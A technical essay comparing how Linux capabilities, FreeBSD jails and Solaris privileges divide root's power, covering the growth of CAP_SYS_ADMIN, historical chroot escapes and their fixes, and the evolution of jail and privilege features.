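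Much of that dispute was about whether it matters that an attacker gets root only "eventually". Some of the routes on Spengler's list work only after an administrator logs in, and a reader pointed out that an attacker who has to wait two days is in a much worse position than one who gets root at once from a downloaded script. The PaX Team replied that even two years is nothing to a real attacker. Both points seem fair, because a delay helps against automated attacks and gives a watchful administrator time to notice an attack, but does little against a patient intruder whom nobody detects.

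Spengler did not really dispute the argument about limited bugs. He wrote that bugs without constraints are rare, and he mainly recommended stopping attackers from running their own code. He argues convincingly that capabilities are weak when they are the only defence, but less convincingly that they are useless.

In *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, a reply to Kerrisk's article, Hallyn (2012) described another advantage of splitting root. Attack code often starts a command shell, but an unmarked shell normally starts without the original process's capability, so the attacker has to do the privileged work inside that process. The ambient set later weakened this protection for programs that use it.

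Capabilities also prevent accidents, even when they would not stop an attacker. In *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, another reply to the article, giraffedata (2012) described processes that can switch to any user's ID but cannot overwrite that user's files until they have switched. A programming mistake that would damage a file if the process ran as root produces an error instead. giraffedata valued the split while accepting that separating one root-equivalent power from another adds little security.

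Whether a capability is equivalent to root also depends on the rest of the system. Spengler deliberately left out machines with further confinement, such as hardened chroots or separate process namespaces, and said his point was that such confinement is needed. Capabilities and outer confinement can strengthen each other. *KubeCap* cites an earlier study in which a substantial share of real exploits still worked inside containers with default settings. In that study, capabilities and other kernel security checks did more to stop privilege escalation than namespaces and resource limits did alone.

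This dependence also makes it more serious when one capability can be used to gain others. An LWN reader gave the example of Linux-VServer, which divides one machine into several virtual servers and uses capabilities to restrict each of them. If an administrator grants a virtual server one extra capability and its users can turn that into others, they gain powers that the administrator meant to withhold. The fact that capabilities help prevent accidents does not make up for this. Solaris 10 later added a kernel rule against this kind of escalation.

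### How CAP_SYS_ADMIN became "the new root"

CAP_SYS_ADMIN weakens the Linux split more than any other capability. It covers mounting file systems, setting the machine's name, controlling disk quotas, administering many devices and much else. Kerrisk wrote that once a program has it, "the game is more or less over". He objected that it offers several routes to the remaining capabilities, and that so many operations require it that a privileged program is more likely to need it than any other capability.

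To show how far this had gone, Kerrisk counted the places in the kernel source that use each capability. Some of his counts covered the whole source, while others left out device drivers and code for non-x86 processors in case they inflated the result.

| Kernel | Code counted | CAP_SYS_ADMIN | All capabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 2.2 (1999) | Without drivers and non-x86 code | 23 | 147 | 16% |
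| Linux 3.2 (2012) | Without drivers and non-x86 code | 167 | 552 | 30% |
| Linux 3.2 (2012) | Whole source | 451 | 1,167 | 39% |
| Linux 5.2 (2019) | Whole source | not given | not given | just over 45% |

In the narrower count, CAP_SYS_ADMIN's share rose from 16% in Linux 2.2 to 30% in 3.2. In the wider count, it rose from 39% in 3.2 to just over 45% in 5.2. Comparing the 16% with the 45% would exaggerate the growth, because the two counts cover different code. In the narrower count, uses of CAP_SYS_ADMIN grew about sevenfold by 2012, while uses of all other capabilities together grew about threefold.

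The last figure, 45%, comes from a comment that Kerrisk added to his article in August 2019. He repeated it that October in a conference talk, *The Linux capabilities model* (Kerrisk, 2019), and his 2025 slides give no newer figure. The 45% therefore describes a kernel older than most of the attempts to split CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

These numbers measure how kernel developers assigned new features rather than how dangerous the capability is. One root-equivalent operation would make it dangerous, and its use in code for a rare device matters less than its use in code for mounting filesystems.

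Kerrisk blamed the way people develop Linux. No central authority decided which capability should govern a new feature, and the comments in the source file defining the capabilities were incomplete and often out of date. A developer who knew that system administrators would use a new feature could look through the list of capabilities, see one named for system administration, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and think it a safe choice. When Kerrisk was writing, the next version of Linux was about to add 13 uses of capabilities, most of them CAP_SYS_ADMIN. The kernel's list of maintainers did not name Hallyn as the person responsible for capabilities until just before that release.

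Other developers defended the choice. In LWN's comments, giraffedata recalled looking through every category for each new privileged operation and almost never finding a better fit. Another commenter, who ran containers, preferred new powers to go to CAP_SYS_ADMIN because everyone already knew it was dangerous. If developers added a power to a harmless-looking capability, a kernel update could give that power, unnoticed, to every container that held the capability.

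Central planning might not have avoided the problem either. VMS, an older operating system with a similar set of privileges, was presumably designed centrally, yet one LWN reader remembered overlaps and odd divisions among its privileges. Another recalled that about six of the 32 were enough to acquire all the others. These are memories from decades earlier, but they suggest that dividing an operating system's powers cleanly is difficult however its developers organise themselves.

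Casey Schaufler traced the catch-all approach to the POSIX working group, in an exchange that began when Kerrisk drafted advice for kernel developers. Kerrisk (2016) quotes his recollection in full in *Re*, a message to the kernel mailing list. According to Schaufler, everyone involved wanted to use capabilities to meet the least-privilege requirement in security evaluations by the NSA, the American intelligence agency. Those evaluations covered only the system's security policy, its rules about who may access what, but many operations unrelated to that policy also needed privilege. The easiest solution was to put all of those operations under one capability and tell the evaluators that they need not examine it.

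Schaufler's account can explain why a broad category seemed reasonable at first, and Kerrisk's can explain why it kept growing under Linux. Neither man set out to weaken the split. With hindsight, Schaufler would have divided the operations outside the policy into two or three groups and merged the powers to change a file's owner or permissions. He still disagreed with Kerrisk's advice to avoid CAP_SYS_ADMIN, because he thought a program that performs one administrative task will probably perform others, so it makes sense for those tasks to share a capability. He also doubted that people would ever agree on the right divisions.

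### Splitting CAP_SYS_ADMIN again

Kernel developers have since created four narrower capabilities for work that used to require CAP_SYS_ADMIN.

| Capability | Added in | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| CAP_SYSLOG | Linux 2.6.37 | Privileged operations on the kernel's message log |
| CAP_PERFMON | Linux 5.8 | Performance monitoring |
| CAP_BPF | Linux 5.8 | Privileged use of BPF, which runs small user-supplied programs inside the kernel |
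| CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE | Linux 5.9 | Operations for saving a running process and restoring it later |

None of the last three capabilities took anything away from CAP_SYS_ADMIN. In Android's copy of the kernel source, the check for BPF succeeds if a process has CAP_BPF or CAP_SYS_ADMIN, and the check for restoring processes works the same way. Kerrisk had proposed this arrangement in 2012 so that existing programs would keep running. A new monitoring tool can therefore hold a smaller privilege than before, but an old one with CAP_SYS_ADMIN is as dangerous as it was.

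CAP_BPF may not be enough on its own. According to *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024), a process also needs CAP_NET_ADMIN to load networking programs and CAP_PERFMON to load tracing programs. Attackers had exploited flaws in BPF so often that its developers closed it to unprivileged users by default. CAP_BPF restores access to that code, so making it a separate capability does not make it safe to give to an untrusted program.

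Some of Kerrisk's readers thought that further splitting would be pointless or even harmful. One said that forty root-equivalent capabilities are no better than one. Another said that keeping capabilities which lead to full root adds complexity and gives a false sense of security. A third wanted to put every root-equivalent operation under a single capability. The argument is sound for operations that are equivalent to root, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN also covers many that are not. For example, a program that managed the kernel's log used to need CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which had several routes to root. After the split it needed only CAP_SYSLOG, from which Spengler found none.

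It therefore makes sense to look first for operations that are useful alone and do not lead to root, as one of the critics recommended. Each operation needs careful study, since mistakenly adding a root-equivalent power to a weak capability would harm every program that already holds that capability. The number of capabilities is also limited, because a capability set has room for only 64 bits, according to the manual page *capabilities(7)*. The page advises developers against capabilities with a single use and calls CAP_SYS_PACCT, which permits only one system call, "probably a mistake".

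Hallyn proposed a hierarchy to make finer splits easier to manage. Broad capabilities such as CAP_SYS_ADMIN would sit above narrow ones such as CAP_SYSLOG, and each program could use whichever level suited it. Kernel developers would promise never to remove a power from an existing capability, so programs could move to the narrower ones over time.

Hallyn also thought that some operations needed redesigning. Mounting a file system is dangerous if a process can mount it over someone else's directory, or if a malicious disk image can crash the kernel code that reads it. He wrote that developers already understood how to allow many mounts safely. A capability bit alone cannot separate safe mounts from dangerous ones, because it records that a process may mount file systems but not which ones or where.

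## FreeBSD jails: a full root inside a limited scope

In the late 1990s R&D Associates, a small web-hosting company, wanted to separate its own services cleanly from those of its customers on the same servers. According to the encyclopedia article *FreeBSD jail*, the request came from the company's owner, Derrick Woolworth. Poul-Henning Kamp wrote the jail code for the company, which contributed it to FreeBSD. Jails were released with FreeBSD 4.0 on 14 March 2000.

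The customers wanted to install their own software and run their own web servers, both of which normally require root access. The company had to protect its own files from the customers and each customer's files from the others. In *Confining the omnipotent root*, a talk abstract addressed to internet providers, Kamp (1999) promised that a server's owner could give people he did not trust root access in one compartment without endangering the rest of the machine.

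A customer who sets up a mail server creates accounts, changes the owners of files and runs programs under several user IDs. Under Linux that takes CAP_SETUID and other root-equivalent capabilities, so splitting root by operation would not have helped much here. A jail gives the customer those powers but limits what the customer can use them on.

### Creating a jail

The administrator first installs a nearly complete copy of FreeBSD in a directory of the host, which is the machine's main environment outside all jails. The copy has its own `/etc`, and so its own accounts and root password, but it needs no kernel or boot loader. Kamp and Watson then start a shell in it with this command:

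```
jail /data/jail/192.168.11.100 testhostname 192.168.11.100 /bin/sh
```

The `jail` command takes a directory, a host name, one IP address and the first program to run. If that program is `/bin/sh /etc/rc` instead of an interactive shell, the usual FreeBSD startup script launches the jail's services, and the customer can log in over the network as if to a separate machine.

The command makes the `jail` system call, which only a privileged process may use. The kernel allocates a data structure called a prison, copies the directory, host name and address into it, and links it to the process that made the call. It sets the prison's reference count to one, then runs the existing chroot code. When a jailed process creates a child, the kernel links the child to the same prison and adds one to the count. It subtracts one when a jailed process exits, and frees the prison when the count reaches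 zero.

FreeBSD 4.0 had no system call for leaving a jail or for changing a prison structure after its creation. It also had no way to put an outside process into an existing jail. If a customer broke his login service, the company's administrator could repair the files or kill processes from the host, but could not open a shell inside the running jail.

Every jail uses the host's kernel, so Kamp and Watson's description of each jail as effectively a virtual machine can mislead a modern reader. The later FreeBSD Handbook calls jails a type of operating system-level virtualization.

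### Repairing chroot

Customers would have root, and a root process could escape an ordinary `chroot`, so Kamp had to fix `chroot` before he could build jails on it. Known escapes used repeated calls to `chroot`, the `..` directory, or the `fchdir` system call.

The kernel used to stop `..` only at a process's latest root, so a confined process could escape by calling `chroot` again on a subdirectory. FreeBSD 4.0 also records the directory of the process's first chroot and stops `..` there too, so calling `chroot` again no longer lets the process escape.

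The `fchdir` call moves a process into a directory that it already has open, without looking up a path. A process could open a directory, change its root to a lower directory, and then use the open descriptor to get outside the new root. The kernel now refuses a `chroot` call from a process that has any directory open.

Careless work on the host can still break a jail's confinement. FreeBSD's *JAIL(8)*, the current manual page for the `jail` command, warns administrators to copy directories out of a jail and never move them. If a directory is moved out while a jailed process is working in it, the process may gain access to files outside the jail. Sharing directories between jails is also risky. FreeBSD VuXML's *Jail chroot escape via fd exchange with a different jail* (2026) records a flaw from February 2026 that two cooperating jails could exploit by passing open directories to each other.

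### Processes and user IDs

The FreeBSD kernel used a macro to decide whether one process may affect another, for example by sending it a signal. The macro compared the processes' user and group IDs. It had become convoluted, so Kamp and Watson replaced it with a function, `p_trespass(p1, p2)`, which makes the same comparisons and adds one test: if `p1` is in a jail and `p2` is not in that jail, the request fails.

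Root in a jail cannot signal or debug a process on the host, but root on the host can do both to a jailed process. Kamp also changed the two interfaces that programs use to list processes, so that a jailed process can list only the processes in its own jail.

All jails and the host share the same numeric user IDs. User 1001 in one jail may be a different person from user 1001 in another jail or on the host, but the kernel does not distinguish them when it checks file permissions. The jails' separate file trees and the test in `p_trespass` normally keep such users apart, but neither protects a jail from the host. Before FreeBSD 15.0, an ordinary host user could interfere with a jailed process that had the same user ID. According to the 15.0 release notes, the kernel now refuses this by default.

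A jail's root can also work with an ordinary user on the host. For example, the jail's root can copy a shell and make the copy setuid root. If the host user can reach that file through the host's directory tree, he can run it outside the jail and become root on the host. FreeBSD's manual page advises administrators to close the jail's directory to ordinary host users and not to give a host account to an untrusted person who has root in a jail.

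### One network address

FreeBSD 4.0 gave each jail one IP address. When a server program starts, it binds to an address and a port, which tells the kernel which incoming connections to send it. For a jailed program, the kernel substitutes the jail's address for whatever address the program supplies. Many servers try to bind to all of the machine's addresses at once. In a jail this succeeds but covers only the jail's address, so a customer's web server needs no changes to run there.

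Programs normally use the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, to contact servers on the same machine. Without special handling, a customer's program connecting to its own database at 127.0.0.1 could have reached one on the host instead. The kernel therefore also rewrites outgoing connections to 127.0.0.1 so that they go to the jail's address.

This keeps local programs working, but a database that binds to 127.0.0.1 so that nobody outside can reach it ends up on the jail's public address, where a firewall has to protect it.

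A host service that listens on all addresses also listens on jails' addresses, and it answers there if the jail has no service on that port. Kamp and Watson told administrators to restrict host services to the host's address and to disable any that could not be restricted at the time, such as `sendmail`. The current manual page still mentions the confusion that can result when a jail's mail server is down and the host accepts its mail.

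### Terminals and devices

Remote login programs use virtual terminals, and a single driver supplies them to the whole machine. Jails needed access to that driver, so Kamp added code to stop two jails from using the same terminal at once.

Most other drivers needed no changes. On Unix, a program reaches a device through a device node, a special file usually found in `/dev`, and a jailed root cannot create one. Programs in the jail cannot open a device unless the administrator puts its node into the jail's file tree. The choice of nodes matters because a jailed root with access to a disk's node could edit the raw disk, including the files of the host and of every other jail.

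### Reviewing 260 root checks

A jailed root still has user ID 0, so without further changes it would pass every root check in the kernel. Someone had to read each check and decide whether a jailed root should pass, which Kamp and Watson call the simplest and most tedious part of the work. They found about 260 checks in the FreeBSD 4.0 kernel and let a jailed root pass only about 35 of them.

The table gives the main results, along with the limits on files, processes and addresses described above.

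| Area | Jailed root may | Jailed root may not |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read or delete any file in the jail, and change its owner or permissions, unless the file's flags forbid it | Mount or unmount file systems, or change the file flags that securelevel protects |
| Processes | Signal any process in the jail | See, signal or debug processes outside it |
| Accounts | Take on any user or group ID | Use those IDs to reach outside the jail |
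| Network | Bind to reserved ports on the jail's address | Use other addresses, open raw sockets, or change interfaces and routes |
| Devices | Use the device nodes that the administrator supplied | Create new ones |
| Kernel | Read its state where the kernel permits | Load modules, write to kernel memory or change most runtime settings |

Kamp and Watson could freely allow a jailed root to switch user IDs because other checks confine a jailed process to the same files and processes whatever ID it takes on. Under Linux capabilities, the power to switch user IDs is equivalent to root.

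Even root could not run `ping` in a FreeBSD 4.0 jail, because `ping` needs a raw socket. Raw sockets gave access to packets on every network interface, and Kamp and Watson did not yet have a way to limit them to one jail. Linux, by contrast, could give `ping` the single capability it needed.

The kernel checked for root with a function called `suser`, which Kamp and Watson changed to refuse jailed roots unless the calling code explicitly admits them. If a programmer adds a privileged operation without considering jails, jailed roots therefore cannot use it. By FreeBSD 5.0, still only about 35 of the kernel's roughly 300 root checks admitted a jailed root. In Linux, by contrast, CAP_SYS_ADMIN kept gaining powers as the kernel grew.

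Refusal by default works only where a programmer remembered to check for root. If new code lets every user change a machine-wide setting, a jailed process can change it too. The default also doesn't protect against bugs in kernel code that jailed processes are allowed to call.

The jail facility took about 400 lines of code, half spread across some 50 existing files and half in two new ones. Changing the `suser` interface altered another 350 lines in about 100 files, but a script made most of those edits. Kamp and Watson considered jails small enough to build into every FreeBSD kernel, with no option to leave them out.

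### The limits of the first version

Kamp and Watson did not design jails to stop cooperating processes from communicating. Processes in different jails can open an ordinary network connection to each other. They can also use a covert channel, which sends information through something not intended for it. For example, one process can keep the processor busy while another measures the delay. This matters little to a hosting company, because its customers are not usually conspiring to share data, but it matters more if a jail holds a secret and a program inside is written to leak it.

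The first version also let one jail starve another of processor time. Ordinary limits on individual processes still applied, and an administrator could use the firewall to restrict a jail's bandwidth. But the scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides which process runs next, took no account of jails, so a customer with many busy processes could take most of the processor. Kamp and Watson suggested adapting lottery scheduling, which shares out processor time by drawing tickets, but patches for it existed only for the old FreeBSD 2.2.

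Kamp and Watson called the management of jails "somewhat ad hoc". The host had no single operation for killing every process in a jail, so an administrator had to find and signal each one while processes in a hostile jail could keep starting more. Host tools also identified a jail by its host name, which the jail's root could change by default, so a malicious customer could confuse the records. Kamp and Watson proposed permanent jail numbers, a system call to signal a whole jail, and a process in each jail to start and stop its services in order.

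### How later versions answered them

FreeBSD's developers dealt with most of these complaints over the next two decades, though not covert communication.

| FreeBSD release | Year | Main changes to jails |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | 2003 | Attaching a process to an existing jail |
| 7.0 | 2008 | Named privilege checks, known as priv(9) |
| 7.2 | 2009 | Several IPv4 and IPv6 addresses per jail |
| 8.0 | 2009 | Nested jails, permissions for each jail, removal of a whole jail, and experimental network stacks (VNET) |
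| 9.0 | 2012 | Resource limits (RCTL) |
| 9.1 | 2012 | A configuration file for jails |
| 12.0 | 2018 | VNET in the standard kernel |
| 14.0 | 2023 | Shared configuration fragments, and an NFS file server inside a VNET jail |
| 15.0 | 2025 | Jail descriptors and protection from ordinary host users with the same ID |

Jails received the permanent numbers that Kamp and Watson had wanted. The `jail_attach` call moves the calling process into the jail with a given number, so an administrator can now open a shell inside it. The `jail_remove` call kills all of a jail's processes and removes any jails below it, according to FreeBSD's later system-call manual. The host can also change many of a running jail's settings. FreeBSD gave up version 4.0's unchangeable jail descriptions to make administration easier, but a process in a jail still cannot change its own limits or leave.

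### More addresses and separate networks

Bjoern Zeeb added support for several addresses per jail, building on an earlier patch by Pawel Jakub Dawidek. An administrator can now give a jail a list of IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, or turn either protocol off. The default maximum is 255 addresses of each kind.

VNET gives a jail its own network stack, with its own interfaces, addresses and routing table, instead of one address on a shared network. Root in such a jail can configure the jail's interfaces and routes without changing the host's, and the jail has its own loopback address at 127.0.0.1.

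VNET jails can also run some services that could not run in jails with a shared network. A March 2023 change in FreeBSD's *git* repository updated the manual to describe running an NFS server, which shares files over a network, inside a VNET jail. The jail's root must be a separately mounted file system. According to the source-tree notes copied by DragonFly BSD, a relative of FreeBSD, the server also cannot use the older UDP form of NFS.

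### Sharing the machine's resources

With RCTL, an administrator can limit how much of the machine a whole jail uses. This rule prevents a jail named `shop` from using more than two gigabytes of memory:

```
rctl -a jail:shop:memoryuse:deny=2G
```

Similar rules limit processor use and the number of processes, and an administrator can also confine a jail to particular processors. If set, these limits address the complaint about customers who use too many resources. Processes in different jails can still observe the remaining competition for the machine, which a covert channel can exploit.

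If two jails share a file system, either can use up all its disk space. Ordinary disk quotas do not help because they count usage by user ID, so user 1001 in one jail and user 1001 in the other share one quota. FreeBSD's manual page recommends a separate file system for each jail.

### Privileges by name and by jail

Since FreeBSD 7.0, kernel privilege checks have specified the privilege required instead of only testing for root. For a jailed process, the kernel refuses any privilege that is not on a list of those allowed in jails. Refusal was also the default in 2000, but the exceptions are now in one place, where a reviewer can read them. Jamie Gritton's *jail: add jail descriptors* (2025) still used this interface for new kernel code.

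These permissions have names similar to those of Linux capabilities, but FreeBSD uses them to decide what root may do in each jail. It does not grant them to individual programs.

At first, administrators could only control what jails were allowed to do through settings that applied to the whole machine. One of these allowed raw sockets in jails and was off by default, according to an old handbook page copied as manpage.me's *jails tuning*. If an administrator turned it on so that one customer could run `ping`, every other customer got raw sockets too. FreeBSD 8.0 replaced such settings with permissions for each jail.

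When root runs `ping` in a jail on current FreeBSD, the kernel checks the request for the raw-socket privilege against that jail's `allow.raw_sockets` permission. If the permission is off, the request fails even though the user ID is 0. If it is on, `ping` gets its socket, and the kernel ensures that its packets carry an address belonging to the jail. The manual page still advises caution before allowing this in an untrusted customer's jail, because raw sockets can reach other parts of the network code.

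The current manual page describes about thirty permissions of this kind, nearly all off by default. Some let root mount certain types of file system, set the machine's clock or administer disk quotas. An administrator can also turn off the special power of user ID 0 in a jail, or give the jail a stricter securelevel than the host's. Setting securelevel per jail overcomes the old objection that it treated every root process alike.

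Per-jail permissions partly bring back the fine-grained settings that Kamp and Watson had offered jails as an escape from. They also bring back the problem of powers that imply others. One permission lets a jail's root control physical devices assigned to virtual machines, and the manual forbids it in untrusted jails. Another lets a jailed login server label its audit records correctly but also lets jailed processes disable auditing. This resembles the overlap between management and auditing that Kamp and Watson had criticised in other systems. However, a FreeBSD administrator can ignore all of these permissions and still have a working jail, whereas a Linux program fails if it lacks a capability it needs.

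### Jails inside jails

A jail can create child jails if its administrator raises its limit on children, which is zero by default. The parent can see and control its children but cannot give them permissions or addresses that it lacks. If the host creates a jail named `foo`, and `foo` creates `bar`, the host sees the second jail as `foo.bar`, while processes in `foo` see it as `bar`. A hosting customer could therefore use root in his own jail to confine his web server without involving the hosting company each time.

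This matches a change in how people use jails. The manual now describes using a jail either as a virtual server with many services or as a container for one application. In the extreme case, a jail may hold a single file, the program to run. The manual recommends starting with a full installation and deleting things until the program stops working, because building up from an empty directory is much harder.

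### FreeBSD 14 and 15

FreeBSD 14.0, released in November 2023 according to the FreeBSD Journal's *15.0* (2025), made modest changes to jails. Administrators can split a jail configuration across several files and include them by pattern. FreeBSD's 14.0 release notes also describe a `chroot` that ordinary users can call, although this had already reached the 13 series. Before calling it, a process must give up the ability to gain privilege from setuid programs, which removes the old danger of running such a program inside a `chroot` with a forged password file.

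FreeBSD 15.0 added jail descriptors because jail numbers could be reused. A jail could disappear after a program looked up its number, and another jail could take that number before the program acted. A jail descriptor works like a file descriptor and always refers to the same jail. A program can arrange for the jail to end when the descriptor closes, and can ask the kernel to notify it when a jail changes or disappears. The new code had a flaw that an attacker could use to gain privilege. In *History log of /freebsd/tests/sys/kern/jaildesc.c*, Mark Johnston (2026) recorded fixing it in May 2026.

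Other additions in 15.0 suit small jails that hold one application. The host can attach storage volumes as it creates a jail, pass a short piece of text to the programs inside, and read or change a jail's kernel settings even if the jail has no tool to do this. The project now publishes FreeBSD images in OCI format, a standard for packaging containers. The release notes for FreeBSD 15.1, released in 2026, list no new jail feature among the general kernel changes.

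## Solaris process privileges: a split with a rule against escalation

In Solaris 10, first released in March 2005, Sun Microsystems split root's power into privileges for different operations and tried to prevent a process from using one privilege to gain the rest. On Linux, a process with permission to change its user ID can switch to user ID 0 and gain full root power. The Solaris kernel allows that switch only if the process already holds every privilege. Similar conditions protect root's files, other processes and the kernel's memory.

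### From Trusted Solaris to Solaris 10

A Solaris privilege is a named power that the kernel checks for, much like a Linux capability. Sun had offered similar privileges for years in Trusted Solaris, a separate edition for customers with strict security requirements. Oracle's *when setuid root no longer means setuid root forced privileges*, published after Oracle bought Sun, explains that Trusted Solaris 8 and earlier could store a list of "forced privileges" with a program file, and the program always ran with them. This required a modified file system, and some backup software could not copy the lists. Sun left the feature out of Solaris 10.

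In Solaris 10, a process therefore usually gets its privileges from whatever started it. An administrator can attach privileges to a user's account, to a background service, or to a command in a rights profile, which lists commands that chosen users may run with extra power. *Less known Solaris features* (2008) gives one user the three privileges needed for DTrace, a tool that traces programs and the kernel:

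```
usermod -K defaultpriv=basic,dtrace_kernel,dtrace_proc,dtrace_user jmoekamp
```

The user's shell has these privileges from the next login.

The release history in Oracle's manual page *privileges (7)* (2022) lists 48 privileges for the first version. Solaris 11.1 had about 80, according to Oracle (2025). Sun avoided a catch-all as broad as CAP_SYS_ADMIN. The Solaris privilege `sys_admin` covers tasks such as setting the machine's name, while mounting file systems, creating device files and controlling the audit system each have their own privilege. Some privileges also form a hierarchy like the one Hallyn later proposed for Linux. For example, `sys_net_config` includes everything that `sys_ip_config` allows.

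### The four sets

Each process has four sets of privileges.

| Set | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Effective | The privileges that the kernel looks for when it checks a request |
| Permitted | The privileges that the process may add to its effective and inheritable sets |
| Inheritable | The privileges that the process passes on when it runs a program |
| Limit | The most that the process and its descendants can obtain |

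A process can always remove privileges from its sets, but it can never enlarge its limit set. When it calls `exec` to run an ordinary program, the kernel applies this rule:

```
new effective = new permitted = new inheritable = limit AND inheritable
```

The limit set stays the same. If the DTrace user's shell removes `dtrace_kernel` from its inheritable set, the shell can still use that privilege, but the programs it starts will not receive it. A change to the limit set has no effect until the next `exec`.

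The Linux rules are longer because Linux program files have their own capability sets. Under the Solaris rule, a launcher can pass a privilege through an unmarked shell script to a server, which Linux could not do until it gained the ambient set. Like the ambient set, the Solaris rule has the drawback that every program later in the chain receives the privilege.

### Rights that ordinary programs can lose

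Linux capabilities cover only root's extra powers, so a Linux process with no capabilities can still start programs and open network connections. In Solaris, Sun also turned some of these ordinary rights into privileges, called the basic set, which every process has by default but can give up.

| Basic privilege | First available | What a process cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| `proc_fork` | Solaris 10 | Create a child process |
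| `proc_exec` | Solaris 10 | Run another program |
| `proc_info` | Solaris 10 | See processes that it has no right to signal |
| `proc_session` | Solaris 10 | Signal or trace processes outside its own session |
| `file_link_any` | Solaris 10 | Create a second name for another user's file |
| `net_access` | Solaris 10, 2010 update | Open a network endpoint |
| `file_read` and `file_write` | Solaris 11 | Read or write files, even where the permission bits allow it |

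The current basic set also includes three privileges for special hardware and for files in `/proc`, a directory that describes running processes. If a process lacks `proc_info`, other users' processes appear not to exist.

An administrator can remove basic privileges to restrict a program that never had any of root's power. The Oracle manual page warns, however, that doing so takes a process outside the Unix standards and may make it fail in unexpected ways. The change history published by illumos, the open-source descendant of Solaris, lists bugs in which Sun's own system programs, including `zlogin`, mishandled basic privileges.

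### Requiring every privilege for total control

The device file `/dev/kmem` gives access to the kernel's memory. A process that can write there could change the kernel's record of its own privileges and give itself all of them. The Solaris kernel therefore allows the write only if the process already has every privilege.

The rule holds permanently only if the limit set is also restricted. An ordinary user's shell has few privileges but normally a full limit set, so it can run a setuid-root program that receives every privilege. An attacker who takes over that program can then write to `/dev/kmem`. Removing even one privilege from the limit set prevents the process and its descendants from ever holding the full set.

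Price and Tucker (*Solaris Zones*, 2004) relied on this when they designed zones, whose processes always lack some privileges. Sun tested the design by giving its employees the root password of one zone and inviting them to read a secret file outside that zone. Someone broke in within hours, but Price and Tucker report that attackers who read the file were usually unable to write to `/dev/kmem`. They give no figures, so the contest is only modest evidence for the rule.

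The kernel sets similar conditions on other routes to root's power.

| Privilege | Route to more power | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| `proc_setid` | Switch to user ID 0 | Every privilege |
| `file_dac_write` | Alter a file that root owns | Every privilege, unless the process already has effective user ID 0 |
| `proc_owner` | Take control of a more privileged process | At least the target's privileges, and every privilege if the target has user ID 0, unless the controlling process already has effective user ID 0 |
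| Any device privilege | Edit a disk directly, bypassing its file permissions | Every privilege |

Spengler classed the Linux equivalents of `proc_setid` and `file_dac_write` as root-equivalent, and the Solaris conditions block the direct routes to root. They help less with `cron`, which runs jobs for root as well as other users and so must either have user ID 0 already or hold every privilege.

The rule also leaves some indirect ways to escalate privileges. The manual page lists no extra condition for `file_dac_read`, which lets a process read any file, so the danger that Kamp and Watson saw in a backup program remains. Oracle's *System Administration Guide* warns that `proc_owner` gives unrestricted read access to all files, and it gives a similar warning about `file_chown_self`, which lets a process give its files to another user. The guide recommends assigning these two privileges to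 a particular command in a rights profile instead of to a user's whole account.

An attacker with `proc_setid` can also become any user other than root. The attacker could switch to an administrator's user ID, change the commands that run when she logs in, and wait for her to use her administrative access. The rule does not cover this because no single step gives the attacker total control.

As on Linux, a process with user ID 0 but few privileges can still change the configuration files that root owns. The manual page states that the process can gain all privileges this way, and advises administrators to run such programs under another user ID with only the privileges they need.

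### Programs that expect user ID 0

Sun had guaranteed that existing programs would keep working, including those that exit unless they run as root. *Role Based Access Control and Least Privileges* gives this guarantee as the reason a standard Solaris system still resembles the old one.

The kernel keeps a flag for each process that shows whether it is privilege-aware. A process becomes aware when it changes its effective, permitted or limit set, or when it sets the flag directly. From then on its user ID no longer affects its privileges. For every other process, the kernel works out the sets from the user ID:

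```
effective = limit set, if the effective user ID is 0
            stored effective set, otherwise

permitted = limit set, if the real, effective or saved user ID is 0
            stored permitted set, otherwise
```

An old server that starts as root has every privilege in its limit set. When it changes all three user IDs to an ordinary account, it falls back to its stored privilege sets, which normally contain only the basic privileges.

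At each `exec`, the kernel tries to clear the flag so that the next program can behave in the old way. It leaves the flag on if a process with user ID 0 has given up privileges that are still in its limit set, because clearing the flag would restore those privileges.

This compatibility means that an unmodified program running as root is as dangerous on Solaris 10 as it was before, unless someone reduces its limit set. Reducing it could have recreated the `sendmail` flaw, in which a setuid-root program lacked the power to stop being root. Sun identified several privileges, including `proc_setid`, as "unsafe" to remove from the limit set. If any of them is missing, the kernel ignores the setuid bit on setuid-root programs, so they run under the user's own ID with no extra privileges.

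Sun also changed some setuid-root programs to drop unneeded privileges soon after starting, but they still ran as root briefly. Solaris 11 Express, a preview of the next version, brought back forced privileges without storing them in the file system. Instead, the kernel looks up the program's path in a rights profile. Oracle shows that `ping` starts under the user's own ID with two extra privileges, `net_icmpaccess` and `sys_ip_config`. After the change, 15 fewer programs actually ran as root. A setuid-root program with no entry in the profile still runs as root.

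### A web server that cannot start a shell

Web servers traditionally start as root because they need port 80, a reserved low-numbered port. In a white paper on preventing attackers from altering web pages, Oracle (2010) instead runs the Apache web server under an ordinary account, `webservd`, with these privileges:

```
basic,!proc_session,!proc_info,!file_link_any,net_privaddr
```

An exclamation mark removes a privilege. On the system in the paper, the server keeps `proc_fork`, `proc_exec` and `net_privaddr`, which allows it to use low-numbered ports. An intruder could still use `proc_exec` to start a shell. The intruder could also run a setuid-root program and look for a flaw in it, because the paper's configuration leaves the server's limit set at its default.

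The server can prevent both by removing `proc_exec` from all four sets once it is running. It needs that privilege to start, because the start-up script has to run the server program.

| Stage | Effective, permitted and inheritable sets | Limit set |
|---|---|---|
| Server starts | `net_privaddr`, `proc_exec`, `proc_fork` | Default |
| Server removes `proc_exec` | `net_privaddr`, `proc_fork` | Default without `proc_exec` |

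The server can now bind to port 80 and create copies of itself to handle visitors. If an attacker takes it over through a buffer overflow and tries to run `/bin/sh`, the kernel refuses because `proc_exec` is not in the effective set. The attacker cannot add it back because it is no longer in the permitted set, and a child process would have the same sets. The attacker cannot run setuid-root programs either, since that also requires `exec`.

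The attacker's code still runs inside the server, however, and can read any file that `webservd` can read, send data over the network and serve false pages to visitors. In the white paper, the server has read-only access to the stored pages, which protects them.

Sun had already restricted one of its own services like this. Prefetch Technologies' *Solaris 10 rpcbind runs with reduced privileges* (2005) lists the privileges of `rpcbind`, which tells other computers how to reach certain network services. The service could use low-numbered ports and create child processes but could not run another program. Its inheritable and limit privilege sets were empty.

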